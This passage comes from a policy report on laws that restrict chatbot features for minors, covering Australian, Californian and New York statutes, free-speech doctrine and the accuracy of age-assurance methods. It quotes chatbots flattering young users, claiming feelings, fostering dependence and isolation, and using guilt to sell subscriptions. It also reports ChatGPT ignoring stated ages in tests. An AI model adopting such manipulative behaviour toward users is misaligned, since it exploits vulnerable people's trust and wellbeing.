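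Australia has since moved in the direction they proposed. In October 2026 the House of Representatives amended a bill on a "digital duty of care" to cover chatbot conduct that "simulates emotional intimacy and encourages or fosters a child's dependence" on it as a substitute for human relationships (Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House*, 2026). The conduct must do both. "I'll be sad without you" simulates intimacy but might not be enough by itself, whereas "No one understands you like I do" comes closer because it sets the chatbot above the child's friends. The amendment does not stop children using chatbots (Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*). Critics nevertheless called the plan an "Orwellian" system of censorship (TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional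 intimacy’*).

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care bill in November. The act covers chatbot providers and gives them specific duties towards under-18s, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. It also lets Australians pursue damages (Information Age, *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions*, 2026). The first powers to take effect cover other matters, such as apps that generate fake nude images, so there is no evidence yet of how the duty works for AI companions.

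### American laws on addictive feeds

American states have mostly tried to change what young people see on social media instead of keeping them off it. Their main target is the personalised feed, in which software picks posts for each user based on data about that user.

| Law | Who is covered | Main rules | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 976 (2024) | Under 18 | No addictive feed without a parent's consent, and no notifications overnight or during school hours without it | Age checks due from January 2027 |
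| New York's SAFE for Kids Act (2024) | Under 18 | No addictive feed without a parent's consent, and no overnight notifications about it without consent | 180 days after the attorney general completes the rules |
| California's AB 1709 (2026) | Under 16 | No addictive features, including infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations | January 2027 |

SB 976 at first applied only if a platform had actual knowledge that a user was a minor. From January 2027, a platform must reasonably determine that a user is an adult before showing them an addictive feed. New York's act also requires platforms to use commercially reasonable methods to determine users' ages, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $5,000 per violation. Neither law affects most chatbots, because both regulate feeds of material that users post or share.

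AB 1709 began as a copy of Australia's rule. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed a version that would have barred under-16s from having accounts on platforms with addictive feeds. Legislators then rewrote the bill so that a platform could keep its younger users by removing the addictive features. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026. Meta had agreed to similar changes weeks earlier in its settlement with the states (KALW, *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids*, 2026).

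Two digital rights groups disagree about what the rewriting achieved. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that AB 1709 is still a ban on social media for under-16s and threatens the privacy and free speech of all Californians. Adults are affected because a platform cannot identify users under 16 without checking everyone's age. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), which had lobbied for the changes, praised legislators for regulating design while preserving young people's access.

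Which of them is right probably depends on the platform. Without recommendations, TikTok would lose most of what people use it for, so the law comes close to a ban there. A teenager who uses Instagram mainly to see her friends' photos and send messages would lose much less. The same question will arise for chatbots, because a companion app that isn't allowed to act like a companion has little left to offer, whereas a general-purpose assistant can stop expressing affection and still help with chemistry homework.

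Meta, Google and TikTok sued in early November to block AB 1709 before it takes effect. Meta argues that the law would make the state "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech" (Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*). The companies also rely on Section 230 (Law360, *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*).

### The free-speech test

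The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits laws that restrict speech, and courts apply it in steps. A judge first asks whether the law regulates speech at all. A rule requiring chatbot companies to encrypt stored conversations does not, so the state would need only a rational reason for it.

If the law regulates speech, the judge asks whether it is content-based, meaning that it applies because of the topic or message. For example, a ban on showing teenagers posts about dieting is content-based, while a ban on all notifications after midnight is content-neutral because it applies regardless of their content.

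Courts normally apply **strict scrutiny** to a content-based law. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and most laws fail this test. Courts apply **intermediate scrutiny** to a content-neutral law, which must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. They apply a separate, more lenient test to advertising and other commercial speech, and misleading advertising gets no protection.

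Protecting children is a compelling interest, but a law that serves it can still violate the First Amendment. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It held that minors have free-speech rights too, and it dismissed the state's psychological studies because they showed correlation rather than causation. The studies that link heavy chatbot use to loneliness also show only correlation.

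A law can also be void for **vagueness** if an ordinary person or company cannot tell what it forbids. Judges apply this rule more strictly to laws on speech, because a company unsure of what is illegal will probably remove lawful speech to be safe.

A company that wants a whole law struck down in advance must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The Supreme Court insisted on this in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which has made such challenges by the technology industry much harder to win.

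### What the courts have decided

**California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act**, passed in 2022, borrowed heavily from the UK's Children's Code. It barred companies from using dark patterns to lead children to do anything "materially detrimental" to their health or well-being. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, sued, and a federal judge blocked the act in 2023 before it took effect.

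In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that one central part of the act was probably unconstitutional. This part required companies to report on whether their services might expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce the risk, which the court thought made them the state's censors. The court sent the rest back to the judge, who blocked the whole act again in March 2025. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit narrowed that second order, finding that NetChoice had not justified blocking everything. But it continued to block the restrictions on dark patterns and on some uses of children's data because their wording was too vague.

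The vagueness ruling matters most for chatbots, because a company can tell whether it has switched off autoplay much more easily than it can tell whether a friendly message is materially detrimental to a particular child's well-being. A ban on "fostering emotional dependence" would raise the same problem unless the law defined dependence by something the company could observe.

**SB 976** has done better in court. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to block its rule on addictive feeds. The judges reasoned that some feeds express a platform's own editorial views while others only respond to what users do, so a court would have to examine each platform separately. This probably explains why Meta, Google and TikTok each sued over AB 1709 in their own names. The court also said it was too early to rule on age checks that would not begin until 2027.

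The state lost on two smaller points. The Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement to hide "like" counts on posts from minors viewing them by default, treating it as content-based and subject to strict scrutiny. The trial judge had already blocked the limits on notifications, even under the more lenient intermediate scrutiny. He objected that they would stop a social network from alerting a teenager at night but let a sports app do so.

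In ***Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*** (June 2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify visitors' ages. The sites argued for strict scrutiny because the checks burden adults, who have a right to see the material. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that minors have no right to see sexual material that is obscene for them, and that a state with the power to keep it from them may also require proof of age.

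The reasoning in *Paxton* depends on the restricted material being unprotected for minors, although supporters of age checks often cite the case as if it approved them for everything online. It would support age checks for a chatbot that offers sexual role-play. Flattery and declarations of friendship are not obscene for anyone, so a state would need a different argument to require age checks for chatbots that offer them.

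### What this means for flattery and claimed feelings

A ban on flattery looks content-based, because the only way to tell whether a chatbot has broken it is to read what the chatbot wrote. If a rule that hides "like" counts calls for strict scrutiny, a rule that forbids "You're the wisest person I know" very probably does too. The state would then have to show that flattery harms minors and that no milder measure, such as a setting that parents control, would work. No trial has tested this on minors. The word "flattery" is also vague, so a company trying to avoid a fine might train its chatbot not to encourage children at all.

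A ban on claiming to have feelings is easier to draft clearly, and the state could argue that it prevents deception. But in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a case about a man who lied about winning a medal, the Supreme Court held that false speech does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. The state has a stronger case when the speaker gains something from the lie. "Subscribe so I don't forget you" is a sales pitch, so it has no protection if it misleads the user. "I'll be sad without you" falls between a sales pitch and a lie told for no gain, because it may keep a subscriber paying but doesn't mention money. A ban would also need an exception for fiction, or it would stop a chatbot from playing a sad character in a story.

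The states' best argument is that a chatbot may not be expressing anyone's views. *Moody* left open whether a feed is protected if it responds only to users' behaviour, and a chatbot that learned to flatter from thumbs-up ratings looks somewhat similar. At an early stage of Garcia's case, a Florida judge declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. But the argument does not overcome users' own right to receive speech. It is also weakest against the more careful companies, because a document like OpenAI's Model Spec is good evidence that a company makes expressive choices.

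Rules on product functions are legally safer. A state could require that persistent memory be off by default for minors, or that sessions end after a set time, without examining what a chatbot says. Such rules would probably face intermediate scrutiny at most, but the fate of California's notification limits suggests that the rules should cover every product that poses the same risk.

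## How services tell children from adults

A rule that protects only minors works only if the company can tell which of its users are minors. There are five main methods.

| Method | What the service learns | What it costs the user | How a minor gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A date of birth, true or false | A few seconds | She types an earlier year |
| Identity document | Her name, date of birth and photo, unless an outside company does the check | Finding the document, and the risk of a leak | She borrows an adult's document or account |
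| Face estimate | An approximate age | A working camera and a picture of her face | She makes herself look older, tries again or asks an adult to pose |
| Inference from behaviour | A guess based on what she does and types | No effort, but continual analysis of her activity | Often she need not try, because the software misses her |
| Signal from the device | An age bracket | One question when someone sets up the device | She sets it up herself with a false age, or uses an adult's |

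Most services still start with self-declaration. In tests for Common Sense Media's autumn 2026 risk assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*, ChatGPT accepted whatever age the testers typed and never asked for proof. An identity document is much better evidence of a date of birth, but it doesn't show that it belongs to the person using it, so services often also ask for a live selfie and compare it with the photo on the document.

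### Estimating age from a face

Developers train facial age-estimation software on photos of people whose ages are known. The software can estimate how old someone looks without identifying them. Researchers usually report its mean absolute error, the average gap in years between the estimated age and the true one.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial algorithms that estimate age from images of faces. Hanaoka (2025) reported in *FATE* that, for people aged 14 to 30, the error ranged from 1.8 years for East European men to 3.3 years for East African women, and was larger for women than for men. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), a review, rates the method low to medium and says it tends to be least accurate for teenagers and young adults.

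An error of two years matters a great deal close to the age limit. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) reports an average error of 2.07 years for its model at the age-18 threshold. If errors of that size followed a bell curve, a service that let in everyone the model judged to be 18 or older would admit about 42% of people aged seventeen and a half and about 12% of those who had just turned 15.

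Services can reduce this problem by setting the pass mark well above the legal age. Regula, a company that sells such software, says a common choice is 25, with a second check, such as an identity document, for anyone who looks younger. On the same bell-curve assumption, fewer than 1% of people aged seventeen and a half would pass, but 88% of 22-year-olds would need the second check.

Real algorithms make more large errors than a bell curve predicts. With a pass mark of 25, the best algorithm in NIST's May 2026 results still passed 1.7% of minors, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. In 2024, Biometric Update reported higher rates on the same kind of photo, from 4.7% to 35.3%. A different algorithm in the May results wrongly rejected 6% of women and 12.8% of men, among the lowest such rates NIST had recorded.

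Selfies taken at home probably produce worse results than NIST's photos, some of which come from immigration offices, where staff use a plain background and ask people to take off their glasses. *The Folly of AI for Age Verification* (2025) points out that poor cameras and lighting cause errors, so people who can't afford better equipment will fail more often.

Teenagers can also try to fool the software. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (2026) tested models with an age limit of 13. In one set of results, a model correctly classified 84.9% of under-age faces, but only 53.3% after the most damaging manipulation. NIST's age tests don't cover another trick, holding up a photo of an adult, and Hanaoka says services usually need other software to detect it.

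### Inferring age from behaviour

A company can also estimate age from how someone uses an account. Chatbots collect more evidence of age than most services, because users tell them about homework, jobs and children.

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tested how well five chatbots could tell children from adults: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. The researchers sent messages written as if by children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, then asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. When a message gave an age, a birthday or a school grade, the chatbots correctly guessed that the user was under 13 at least 93% of the time. When the messages gave only hints, such as a favourite television programme, the chatbots were right 19% of the time after one hint and 42% after six. For the 11-year-old, they were right after six hints in only one of 15 conversations.

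The chatbots did better at telling teenagers from adults. In the longer conversations, they put the teenager in the right age group 87% of the time and the adult 99%. But this was an easy test, because the teenager asked about school exams and the adult about negotiating a salary. A 17-year-old with a Saturday job and a 19-year-old student would be much harder to tell apart.

None of the chatbots ended any of the 720 conversations with a simulated child, although all five companies' policies exclude under-13s (Google makes an exception for supervised accounts). The researchers call this "willful ignorance", which may be unfair, because a chatbot's guess about a user's age doesn't necessarily reach the systems that manage accounts. But connecting the two would not be hard. When the researchers instructed Google's Gemini 3 model to end chats with anyone it was confident was under 13, it did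 so in 59 of 60 tests in which the child stated an age or grade.

What a user says in a chat can matter under laws that depend on a company's actual knowledge of a user's age. The FTC's guidance on children's privacy says that a company may, in some circumstances, have actual knowledge if a child announces her age. If courts apply the same reasoning to chatbots, an operator may have actual knowledge that a girl is a minor when she registers as 19 but later types "I'm 15".

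### California's age signal

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, signed in October 2025, moves the task of asking users' ages from each app to the device. From January 2027, the person who sets up a phone or computer enters the user's age or date of birth, and a parent does this for a child. The operating system or app store then tells apps which of four brackets the user is in: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. Developers can rely on this information to comply with other California laws that require age checks, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025).

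Suppose a mother sets up a phone for her 15-year-old daughter, who then installs a companion app. The app must request the signal, which gives her age range, 13 to 15, but not her name or birthday. The act then treats the app's developer as having actual knowledge of her age range, so the company can't avoid its duties by failing to ask. A developer that breaks the act can be fined up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, according to Free Speech Coalition's *California AB 1043*.

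The main weakness is that nobody checks the age entered at the start. If a 13-year-old sets up her own tablet and says she is 30, every app that relies on the signal will treat her as an adult. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, notes that legislators also dropped a requirement to offer the signal to websites. A chatbot that someone uses only in a browser may therefore never receive it.

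### Where to set the threshold

A classifier that predicts age usually produces a score, and the company decides how high the score must be before it treats someone as a minor. In a hypothetical service with 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, a classifier that catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults would flag 90 minors and 45 adults. A third of the people it flagged would be adults, and it would miss 10 minors.

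The company can change these results by moving the threshold. The figures below are also invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Setting | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (catches 70% of minors, flags 1% of adults) | 70 | 30 | 9 | 11% |
| Original (90% and 5%) | 90 | 10 | 45 | 33% |
| Strict (97% and 15%) | 97 | 3 | 135 | 58% |

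The strict setting catches seven more minors than the original setting and flags 90 more adults. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on what happens to the people flagged. A strict setting seems reasonable if an adult only loses romantic role-play until she proves her age, but wrongly flagging her does much more harm if she loses a companion she has talked to every night for a year.

A regulator can't judge a service from its detection rate alone, because the share of minors among users also affects how many of the people flagged are adults. If only 20 of the 1,000 users were minors, the original classifier would flag 18 minors and 49 adults, so nearly three-quarters of the people it flagged would be adults.

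Appeals introduce new errors. Suppose all 45 adults in the original example take a selfie test and pass, but nine of the 90 minors also pass. The service would then treat 19 minors as adults, up from 10.

### ChatGPT's age prediction

ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. The Decoder, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, put the number under 18 at about 100 million and said that OpenAI's system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. If that rate applied to all ChatGPT users under 18, the system would misclassify about 12 million of them.

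The error rate became public because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" with erotic content. Keegan reports in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* that the company's mental health advisers unanimously opposed the plan and that people inside the company warned minors would gain access. OpenAI postponed the feature.

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long an account has existed, when and how the user is active on it, and what age she gave. It may also use the general topics she talks about. If a user says she is between 13 and 17, or the model estimates that she is under 18, ChatGPT switches to its under-18 version, which OpenAI relaunched in August as ChatGPT for Teens.

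An adult whom the model mistakes for a minor keeps her account and receives an email and a prompt to verify her age. She can ignore both and keep using the teenage version. To leave it, she must verify her age through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the company stops predicting her age once she has verified it. It is unclear how many adults have to do this. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from some who were stuck in the teenage version, but an error rate can't be calculated from complaints alone.

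There is better evidence of services mistaking children for adults. Common Sense Media's testers registered several ChatGPT accounts as 19-year-olds and then wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts on topics such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teenage version, even after testers said they were 13 and it acknowledged this.

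The test covered only a week, and OpenAI's model may need longer to change its estimate. But the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it chooses the safer version when it isn't confident about someone's age. The model may give too much weight to the age a user gave at sign-up.

Detecting minors also helps only if the under-18 version treats them differently. Under OpenAI's rules for that version, ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. In Common Sense Media's tests, it consistently refused direct requests for romantic or sexual role-play. But its answers on friendship and attachment were mostly the same as before the August launch. When a tester said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

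### ChatGPT's parental controls

Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's. They can then set Quiet Hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode. They can also control some other features, including memory. Parents can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if it detects signs of suicide, self-harm, violence or an eating disorder.

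Parental controls require the teenager's cooperation, because she can refuse to link her account to a parent's or remove the link later. Common Sense Media found that she can also get round Quiet Hours by changing the time zone on her phone. Many parents will never turn the controls on. Common Sense Media says that such controls on social media fail to help most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

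The notifications to parents are also unreliable, so the absence of one doesn't show that a child is safe. Common Sense Media linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly for up to an hour. No parent received a notification. OpenAI responded that notifications start only after accounts have been linked for about three hours, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer. Accounts with weeks of such conversations produced four notifications in total, one three days after the first serious message. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also found that alerts varied across four countries, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026).

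### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats

Character.AI went further than OpenAI and removed its main feature for minors. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that it first limited these chats to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks. Minors could still make videos and stories with the characters. The phase-out was gentler than Replika's sudden removal of erotic role-play, though four weeks is short for someone who depends on a chatbot.

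To find minors, Character.AI introduced a model that estimated users' ages partly from the kinds of characters they chose, according to TechYes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. It also used outside services such as Persona, and planned to use face checks and government documents if the other methods were not enough, TechBriefly (2025) reported. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) found that child safety advocates praised the ban, but the age-checking plan drew questions. Around that time, Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that the app asked only for a date of birth, which users could easily fake.

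Character.AI does not seem to have published error rates for its model, and there seem to be no reliable figures on where its teenage users went. Some may have registered again as adults, moved to ChatGPT or a companion app with weaker safeguards, or stopped using chatbots. We therefore can't tell whether the ban reduced emotional dependence or mostly moved it elsewhere. A regulator that orders a similar ban could find out by surveying the same teenagers before and after, as Australia's regulator did for its social media ban.

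### The privacy objection

Age checks intrude on adults as well as minors, and this is a bigger problem for chatbots than for most websites because an identity document could connect a person's legal name to what she has told a chatbot about her marriage or health. Identity data can also leak. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* cites a 2025 breach at the chat platform Discord that exposed identity photos of about 70,000 users.

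Supporters reply that a service can delete the evidence at once or leave it with a third party. OpenAI uses a third party, Persona, which deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age, never the selfie or document. This largely answers the worry that OpenAI itself will misuse the images. It protects less well against theft, because Persona can hold the images for up to seven days and a company that checks ages for many services is an attractive target. The Discord photos, for example, leaked through an outside contractor.

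An age signal from the device exposes less personal information, because users give their age once and each app receives only an age bracket. Reason Foundation's *Examining California's Digital Age Assurance Act* welcomes the Californian law for this reason, but warns of complications if legislators later combine it with more restrictive laws. One obvious risk is that they will require documents at setup instead of accepting a declared age, which would undo much of the privacy benefit.

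Inferring age from behaviour requires no documents, but the company has to keep analysing what everyone does. A ChatGPT user who dislikes this can stop it by verifying her age with Persona, though that is also intrusive. An operator could avoid much of this intrusion by giving everyone the version designed for minors and asking for proof of age only from adults who want features it leaves out, such as erotic role-play. Far fewer people would then have to prove their age, but those who did would reveal something about themselves by asking.

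## New York's ban on twelve chatbot features for minors

From 1 January 2027, New York will restrict how chatbots behave towards users unless the operator has established that they are adults. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. It bars twelve kinds of feature, including flattery and claims to have feelings, and goes much further than two earlier New York laws on AI companions.

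### The two earlier laws

New York's 2025 companion law took effect on 5 November that year and protects users of all ages. AGORA's archive of AI legislation includes the text as *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025). An operator must make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or mention self-harm, and must refer them to a crisis service. It must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and then at least every three hours. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

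The 2025 law doesn't limit manipulation. A companion chatbot can flatter a 12-year-old for three hours, remind her that it isn't human, and then continue flattering her. The law also defines an AI companion narrowly, as a system designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for research, technical assistance or efficiency, so the makers of general-purpose assistants can reasonably argue that the law doesn't apply to them.

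The state's 2026 budget included the Safe by Design Act, which mainly aims to protect children from adult predators on social media and other online platforms, but also restricts AI companions there. Both the sponsor's office, in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Proposal to Protect Kids Online Included in State Budget*, and Common Sense Media say the restriction applies by default, which implies that someone can lift it. Public Citizen's tracker of state bills, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, calls it a ban, which is probably too strong. The provision probably matters most for chatbots built into a larger service, such as Snapchat's My AI.

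### Which chatbots S9051B covers

S9051B applies to any "covered AI companion". The bill's text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), defines the term to include any generative AI system that people use by typing or speaking in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". Despite the name, a chatbot doesn't have to simulate a relationship to fall under the act, so ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude almost certainly do.

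Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) points out that no court or regulator has confirmed this reading. Still, it matches what the bill's supporters intended. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, a fact sheet for legislators, argued that more young people use general-purpose chatbots than companion chatbots and that both can cause the same harm. It added that a child who starts with schoolwork and moves on to personal topics is more likely to treat the answers as advice from a trusted friend.

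The act exempts a chatbot if its only job is to:

- serve a business's customers or tell them about its products
- help people with research, technical problems or working more efficiently
- support a business's own staff or internal work

A customer-service or research chatbot keeps its exemption only if it "is unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". This test is hard for a language model to meet, because even if a shop instructs its chatbot to discuss only deliveries, a determined user can often get it to discuss something else. A strict judge might then decide that the chatbot was always able to do so. Schools and tutoring companies have no exemption of their own.

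### The twelve features

The act defines an unsafe feature as a design feature that does any of the following at any point in an interaction. The examples are invented.

| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is a person or character who is human, alive or has human emotions | "I was so nervous for you today." |
| Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or an authority figure's role | "As your therapist, I'd wait a week." |
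| Giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them | "I think your dad is being unfair." |
| Flattery or sycophancy | "Nobody your age writes like this." |
| Unprompted questions or comments about the user's emotions | "Are you lonely tonight?", in the middle of algebra |
| Using health information or personal matters that the user disclosed over twelve hours ago or in an earlier session | "Did your mum calm down after Sunday?" |
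| Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature | "There's more to me than code." |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals or suitable adults | "Let's keep this between us." |
| Putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails | Continuing an absorbing story when its own rules call for a crisis message |
| Endorsing, promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug or alcohol abuse | Tips for a dangerous crash diet |
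| Sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | An explicit role-play |
| Any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general lists it in regulations | None so far |

An operator can break most of these rules without harming anyone or intending to, which avoids the problem of proving causation that Megan Garcia and the Raines faced in their lawsuits. The usual test for deception is whether something would mislead a reasonable consumer, but the act's test is stricter because it expressly protects "credulous and unthinking minors". An operator's best defence is probably that a single stray compliment is not a "design feature". The words "at any point" weaken that defence, but a judge may still expect the state to show a pattern.

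The ban on chatbots claiming to be human covers fictional characters, so a chatbot playing a lovesick prince would break it even if it permanently displayed a notice that it was software. The act is therefore broader than a ban on claiming feelings would be. In the study of Reddit users who called their chatbot use addictive, more were absorbed in role-play than attached to a companion.

**Flattery.** The New York State Senate's first version of the bill, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), barred flattery only when the chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety. An amended Senate version dropped that condition, and the final act still doesn't define flattery.

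**Memory.** A chatbot may not use personal matters from an earlier session, however recent, and the act doesn't define a session. If closing the app ends a session, a girl who mentions her parents' divorce at four o'clock and reopens the app at five has to bring it up again before the chatbot can refer to it. The act restricts only the use of such information, although LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, quotes Hochul as saying that chatbots will no longer be allowed to "keep" sensitive information about a minor's health. A company could still store a minor's confidences, and they could leak.

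**Engagement.** This rule applies only when an output overrides the chatbot's own guardrails, so it does little to restrict an operator whose chatbot has few of them. The act sets no time limits and doesn't generally forbid prolonging a conversation. In the farewell experiments, people stayed longest after a reply that hinted at something they would miss. A reply such as "Before you go, there's one more thing" would probably be lawful, because it doesn't express feelings or refer to a relationship.

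Parents cannot waive any of these rules, although New York lets them waive its limits on addictive feeds. About half the parents in a study by Kim and colleagues preferred the warmer of two chatbot styles for their child, so the act overrides the preference of many parents.

### Why unchecked adults get the restricted version

The act bars the twelve features unless the operator has used a permitted method to determine that the user is not a "covered minor", so an operator who never asks users' ages must give everyone the restricted version. The definition of "covered minor" seems to conflict with this rule. It requires the operator to have actual knowledge that the user is under 18, which on its own suggests that an operator who never asks has no duties.

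| User in New York | What the operator has established | Version she may receive |
|---|---|---|
| A 15-year-old who gives her real age | She is a minor | Restricted |
| A 40-year-old who has not taken an age check | Nothing | Restricted |
| A 40-year-old who passes a check | She is an adult | Full |
| A 15-year-old whom a face scan mistakes for an adult | She is an adult, wrongly | Full, until the operator learns her age |

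The standards in the two clauses conflict less than the Business Council of New York State, a business lobby group, argued in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. The actual-knowledge clause protects an operator that checked someone's age and got it wrong, but it doesn't excuse an operator from checking. The drafting is still clumsy, because "covered minor" is defined by what the operator knows, and an operator doesn't need a face scan to determine what it already knows.

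Companies must verify users' ages only if they want to offer the barred features, although Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, reported the requirement without this condition. An operator could instead give every New Yorker the restricted version without checking ages, but adults would then lose role-play, opinions and most personal memory. Few general-purpose services are likely to choose this, and a companion app that did would give up most of its product. Adults who use Replika will therefore probably have to prove their age or lose these features.

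Until permanent rules apply, the act requires operators to check users' ages with a reasonable method that guards against circumvention. An operator may rely on a user's own statement only if she says she is a minor. The operator must offer at least two methods, one of which must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. It must delete age information immediately after the check, unless another law requires it to keep it.

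These conditions could rule out some current practices. The age signal that California will require from phones and computers is probably not enough to unlock the full version, because nobody has verified the age it passes on. OpenAI's arrangement with Persona may also need to change, because Persona can hold selfies and identity documents for up to seven days.

The permanent standards come from the SAFE for Kids Act, New York's law on addictive feeds, and from any further rules the attorney general adds. The SAFE rules take effect on 25 January 2027, 24 days after S9051B does. PoliticsNY's *Hochul and AG James announce final rules* (2026) lists government documents, images or video, and cross-checks of email addresses and phone numbers among the accepted methods. The law firm ZwillGen notes in *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* that the rules set out how to judge whether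 a method is accurate, reliable and private enough, without prescribing a technology.

### Penalties and rulemaking

Only the attorney general can sue under S9051B, and the office must run a website for public complaints. The attorney general can ask a court to stop or prevent a violation and to order refunds, damages, the surrender of profits and civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, which could cost the company more than the fines if its main model was trained on such data.

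The act doesn't specify whether a violation is one message, one user or one feature. If a judge counted each message as a violation, 1,000 flattering replies to minors would carry a maximum penalty of $25 million. A judge could impose less, but the uncertainty alone gives companies a strong reason to be cautious.

The bill originally let injured people sue too, and seek punitive damages. If a chatbot encouraged a user to harm herself and she then did, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed unless the company proved otherwise. Legislators removed these provisions, so bereaved families who want to sue must still rely on older law.

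The attorney general can write any rules needed to enforce the act, and can add to its list of unsafe features, but only features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. Autoplay, for instance, would probably not qualify. The Business Council overstated the problem when it objected that the power to add features had "no legislative guardrails".

### The test conversation under S9051B

If the 15-year-old in the test conversation were in New York, and the operator knew her age or had not checked it, all six messages would probably be unlawful.

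| Message | Rules it would break | How clear the case is |
|---|---|---|
| "I've been thinking about you." | Claimed humanity, claimed relationship | Fairly clear, though the operator might argue that a notification comes before any interaction |
| Raising what she confided two days ago | Use of personal matters | Very clear |
| "You're the wisest person I know." | Flattery | Fairly clear, despite the missing definition |
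| "No one understands you like I do." | Claimed relationship, emotional appeal | Fairly clear, and arguably it also encourages isolation |
| "Leaving already? I'll be sad without you." | Claimed emotions, emotional appeal | Very clear |
| "Subscribe so I don't forget you." | Emotional appeal, perhaps deception | Fairly clear |

If "don't forget you" in the sales pitch means remembering what she has confided, the operator would also be selling her something it cannot lawfully provide, because the act forbids the chatbot to use those confidences in a later session. The chatbot could still say "Goodnight" when she does, and offer to save her chemistry notes.

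If a face scan had wrongly classified her as an adult, the operator could send her all six messages without breaking the act. It would have to stop if she then typed "I'm 15" and a court treated that as giving the operator actual knowledge.

### Essays, tutors and other ordinary requests

Some ordinary requests are easy to answer under the act, and others are not. Suppose the same girl asks for feedback on an essay. "I think this is brilliant" is framed as a personal opinion and may be flattery. "The opening is clear, but the second paragraph gives no evidence" avoids both problems and is more useful. The act does not explicitly forbid accurate praise, and a sensible judge would not treat "You got all ten right" as flattery. The Business Council worried about a tutor that says "I think you did a great job on that answer", but the tutor could say what was good about the answer instead.

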